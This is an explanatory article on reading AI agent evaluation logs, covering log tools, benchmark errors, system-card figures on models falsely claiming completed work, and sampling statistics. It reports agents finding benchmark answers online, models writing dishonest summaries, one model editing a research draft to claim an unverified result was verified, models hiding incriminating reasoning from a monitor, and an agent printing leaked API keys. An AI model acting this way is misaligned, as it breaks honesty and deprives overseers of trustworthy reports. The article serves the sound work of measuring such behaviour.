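Evaluators use special software to search and label logs. Inspect, an open-source framework from the UK AI Security Institute, runs evaluations and stores them in a standard format. Its viewer lets a person open one run and read the messages, tool calls and score together. Meridian Labs' Inspect Scout and Transluce's Docent work on whole collections. In Docent, an evaluator describes a behaviour in plain language, and a model labels each transcript and points to its evidence. Kirgis and colleagues used Docent for τ-Bench. (Their team includes people from Transluce, Meridian Labs and the UK institute, so they have an interest in the method's success.)

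*Seven simple steps for log analysis in AI systems* (2026) sets out a procedure for analyzing agent logs, using Inspect logs from the 40 hacking challenges in the Cybench benchmark. It starts with the purpose of the analysis, because checking that an evaluation worked properly requires different evidence than measuring what an agent can do.

Kirgis and colleagues collected errors that people had found by reading the logs of published benchmarks:

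| Benchmark | What the logs revealed | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Cybench | Agents found the answers in write-ups online | Too high |
| SWE-Bench, which tests bug fixing | Agents could read the later fix in the project's Git history | Too high |
| HCAST, a set of software tasks | A bug in the scoring | Too low by 16% for Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
| CORE-Bench, on reproducing research | Too narrow a range of accepted answers | Too low by 17% for Claude Opus 4.5 |

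In another case, Transluce raised an agent's score on a cybersecurity benchmark by 10% just by installing missing Python packages. Correcting problems found in logs can therefore raise a score as well as lower it. Before correcting a score, an evaluator should check how often the problem occurs in passed and failed runs. If agents cheated only in runs they failed anyway, the cheating didn't inflate the score, though it may still be a safety concern.

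### False completion claims in system cards

AI companies publish a *system card* with most major models, describing how they tested the model and what risks they found. Recent cards include tests of whether the model misreports its own work.

Anthropic published its card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June 2026. In one of the card's tests, a model must summarise a coding session with failing tests and missing features. According to Digital Applied's (2026) review of the card, Sonnet 4.6, an earlier model, wrote a dishonest summary 65.2% of the time, compared with 4.6% for Fable 5 and 3.7% for Opus 4.8. The card also describes failures from everyday use at Anthropic. According to *Mythos 5 Failure Log* (2026), these came from 886 real sessions and included skipping checks that would have taken almost no effort and presenting guesses as facts.

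A model's honesty can improve in one respect and decline in another. Mythos 5.1, a later model, is less likely than its predecessors to falsely claim that it has completed a task, but Anthropic also found it less honest under pressure. It more often followed operator instructions to assert things it knew were false.

OpenAI simulated GPT-5.6 Sol's replies to real ChatGPT conversations, as it had for GPT-5.4 Thinking, and estimated that the model would misrepresent completed work about 30% less often than GPT-5.5. That estimate is uncertain because when OpenAI simulated GPT-5.5 and compared the results with that model's real traffic, the simulated rates were typically off by a factor of 1.5, which is larger than the factor of 1.43 that a 30% drop represents. Some of the error may cancel out, since both models went through the same simulation. OpenAI also tested several behaviours at a loose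 statistical threshold without correcting for the number of tests, so one or more of the apparent changes could be due to chance.

The same card reports that in OpenAI's own coding work, GPT-5.6 Sol took seriously unwanted actions more often than GPT-5.5. In one case, a script had been given the expected answer to an equation, but the model edited a research draft to say that the equation had been computed and verified, which it knew was untrue.

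OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) compares that model with GPT-5.6 Sol in three ways:

| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Coding tasks chosen to tempt the model into misreporting its work | Sol misreported four times as often |
| Questions that need a web search, with no working search tool | Sol failed to mention the problem ten times as often |
| Simulation of 54,218 internal coding tasks | Less serious flags on 13.62% of tasks for Astra and 19.46% for Sol, and serious flags on 0.063% and 0.135% |

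In its summary, OpenAI emphasises the last pair of numbers, which show that serious flags halved. But OpenAI usually classes exaggerated claims of success as less serious, so the fall from 19.46% to 13.62% is more relevant to false reports, though it also covers other kinds of misbehaviour.

Part of the improvement may also come from the monitor, which identified misbehaviour by reading the model's private reasoning. OpenAI found that Astra is less likely than Sol to put incriminating information there, so fewer flags could mean that Astra misbehaved less, that its misbehaviour was less visible, or both. Astra also mentioned the possibility of a test more often in its reasoning, in 9.6% of tasks compared with 2.8% for Sol. When OpenAI excluded tasks in which either model did this, Astra still had about 57% fewer serious flags. This suggests that awareness of testing doesn't explain the whole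 improvement, but it doesn't show whether Astra's misbehaviour was less visible.

### What can be compared between companies

The safest comparison is between two models on the same test in the same card. Comparing different cards from one company is riskier because the tests change. OpenAI changed its simulation so much between GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.6 that it couldn't fairly check its earlier forecasts. Between GPT-5.6 and Astra, it increased the number of misbehaviour categories from 6 to 11, and it later added results for Astra on updated versions of some tests. To show progress, a company should rerun the old model on the new test.

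Rates from different companies can't be compared unless someone runs the same test on both companies' models. The choice of test can make a large difference. Fable 5 wrote dishonest summaries 4.6% of the time in Anthropic's test, but 75% of its reports on incomplete reviews in OverclaimBench were misleading. This gap could exist without any change in the model, because Anthropic's test is about failures in a coding session, while in OverclaimBench the agent has to account for files it skipped in its own long review.

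Companies also count different things. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1 took certain unwanted actions in fewer than 0.01% of monitored *completions* (single model responses), while OpenAI's 0.063% for Astra is a share of tasks. A session with 60 tool calls has about 61 completions, so a rate of 0.01% per completion could mean a problem in 0.6% of such sessions, almost ten times OpenAI's figure. The two companies also count different behaviour, so converting the units wouldn't make the comparison fair.

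An outside benchmark that runs every model, such as OverclaimBench, is better evidence for a buyer comparing companies. It still tests each model together with a harness, so its results may not apply to someone who uses the model in different software.

### Publishing a result others can check

An evaluator can make a result checkable by taking these steps:

1. Define each label before the runs, with the evidence that would count for and against it. Dhuri published the hypotheses and analysis code the day before the main run. This made a later mistake easy to see. A script had run some groups only behind a filter that blocked forbidden requests, so Dhuri couldn't measure what those agents would have done without it, and the paper reports this.
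2. Save everything the model received. *TRACE*, the system presented by Hagar (2026), in *From Benchmarks to Behaviors*, stores the full text sent before each response, every tool definition and call, and all file changes. It also records the model requested and the model the provider actually served. In Dhuri's study, Codex ran a different model from the planned one, and Gemini CLI sometimes recorded two models within a single step.
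3. Test the parser on one run where the event happened and another where it couldn't have. This should be done again after every harness update.
4. Record "can't tell" separately from "no". Publish the score with and without runs that ended in a technical failure or hit a time limit.
5. Read a random sample of runs by hand, including runs that the detector didn't flag. The reader shouldn't know which agent produced a run or how the detector labelled it.
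6. Keep the automatic label beside the human correction, and publish both. Adeniji and colleagues do this in their viewer, so a reader can see what changed.
7. Repeat the runs. When Adeniji and colleagues ran gpt-oss-20b twice on the same 432 questions with identical settings, 34 answers changed between right and wrong.

Skipping the unflagged runs in step 5 is an easy mistake. Dhuri made it at first, checking only the messages that a text search had flagged as an agent asking for confirmation before a destructive action. Later passes brought the total to 28 messages, of which the search had found 7. Automatic code checkers in the same study had the opposite problem, as all 31 possible bugs they reported were false alarms.

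### How many runs to read by hand

Suppose an evaluator has 1,000 runs by one agent, and a model judge flags 150 of them for falsely claiming completion. The evaluator reads a random 50 of the flagged runs and 150 of the other 850:

| | Runs | Read by hand | False claims found | Estimated total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 150 | 50 | 40 (80%) | 120 |
| Not flagged | 850 | 150 | 6 (4%) | 34 |

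An estimated 154 runs, or 15.4%, contain a false claim. The judge's figure of 15% is close only by luck, because its roughly 30 wrong flags nearly offset the roughly 34 false claims it missed. With another agent, these errors might not balance.

The 95% interval for the true rate is roughly 12% to 19%. If another agent scored 13% with a similar interval, the evaluator couldn't conclude that the second agent was more honest. The judge's *precision*, the share of its flags that were right, is 80%. Its *recall*, the share of false claims it caught, is about 120/154, or 78%. Recall is much less certain because it is based on only six missed claims. With a sample of this size, the judge could plausibly have missed from 16 to 72 false claims.

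If a reader finds no false claims in *n* random unflagged runs, the true rate among such runs could still be as high as about 3/*n*. For 50 runs, that limit is 6%, or 51 of the 850. Lowering it to 1% requires reading about 300 runs without finding a false claim.

Reading all 200 sampled runs in full would take 200 hours if each run has 60 steps and each step takes a minute to read. Checking only the completion claim might take five minutes per run, or about 17 hours for all 200. An evaluator can realistically spend that long on a published result, and can report the counts in the table so that others can recalculate the intervals.

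A random sample of 200 runs will probably contain no rare, serious events such as deleted databases. For these events, Kirgis and colleagues suggest designing the search to miss as few cases as possible and accepting more false alarms, since a person can easily check every flag when there are only a few.

### The case against releasing every log

Publishing the logs would let other people repeat all of this, but there are good reasons to hold some back. The most serious is *contamination*, in which a benchmark's answers reach the models it is meant to test. A log of a successful run contains the solution. Agents have already found Cybench answers in blog posts and opened benchmark datasets on the web during a test, and they could search a public archive of logs too. The archive could also end up in the training data for the next models.

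Agent logs can expose private information even when the tasks are artificial. Dhuri used small projects built for the study and made-up access tokens, but the test software left real keys for four AI providers where the agents could read them, and one agent printed all four into its output. Logs of real work pose a much greater privacy risk because they also contain customers' messages and private code, and removing names may not hide whom they describe. Companies may also object that logs reveal trade secrets, such as their instructions to the model.

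Cost is a weaker objection to reading logs. Having a judge read 1,000 runs of 170,000 tokens once takes 170 million tokens, which is a lot for a small research group. But the agent itself processes far more text, because it resends the conversation with every request. In the earlier storage example, it processed about 34 times the text of the finished session, so one reading by a judge would add roughly 3%. Discounts for repeated text would make the agent's share cheaper. Preparing logs for release costs more, because someone has to search them for secrets and answer questions about them.

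Kirgis and colleagues recommend removing identifying details from logs and giving independent evaluators controlled access. That seems a fair compromise for a benchmark still in use. The evaluator can publish the labels, the parser, the judge's instructions, the error counts and a few complete runs on retired tasks. Outside reviewers can inspect a random sample of the rest, which they should draw themselves. The evaluator can also publish a hash of all the logs on the day of the results, then release the logs when the benchmark is retired, so that anyone can confirm nobody changed them.
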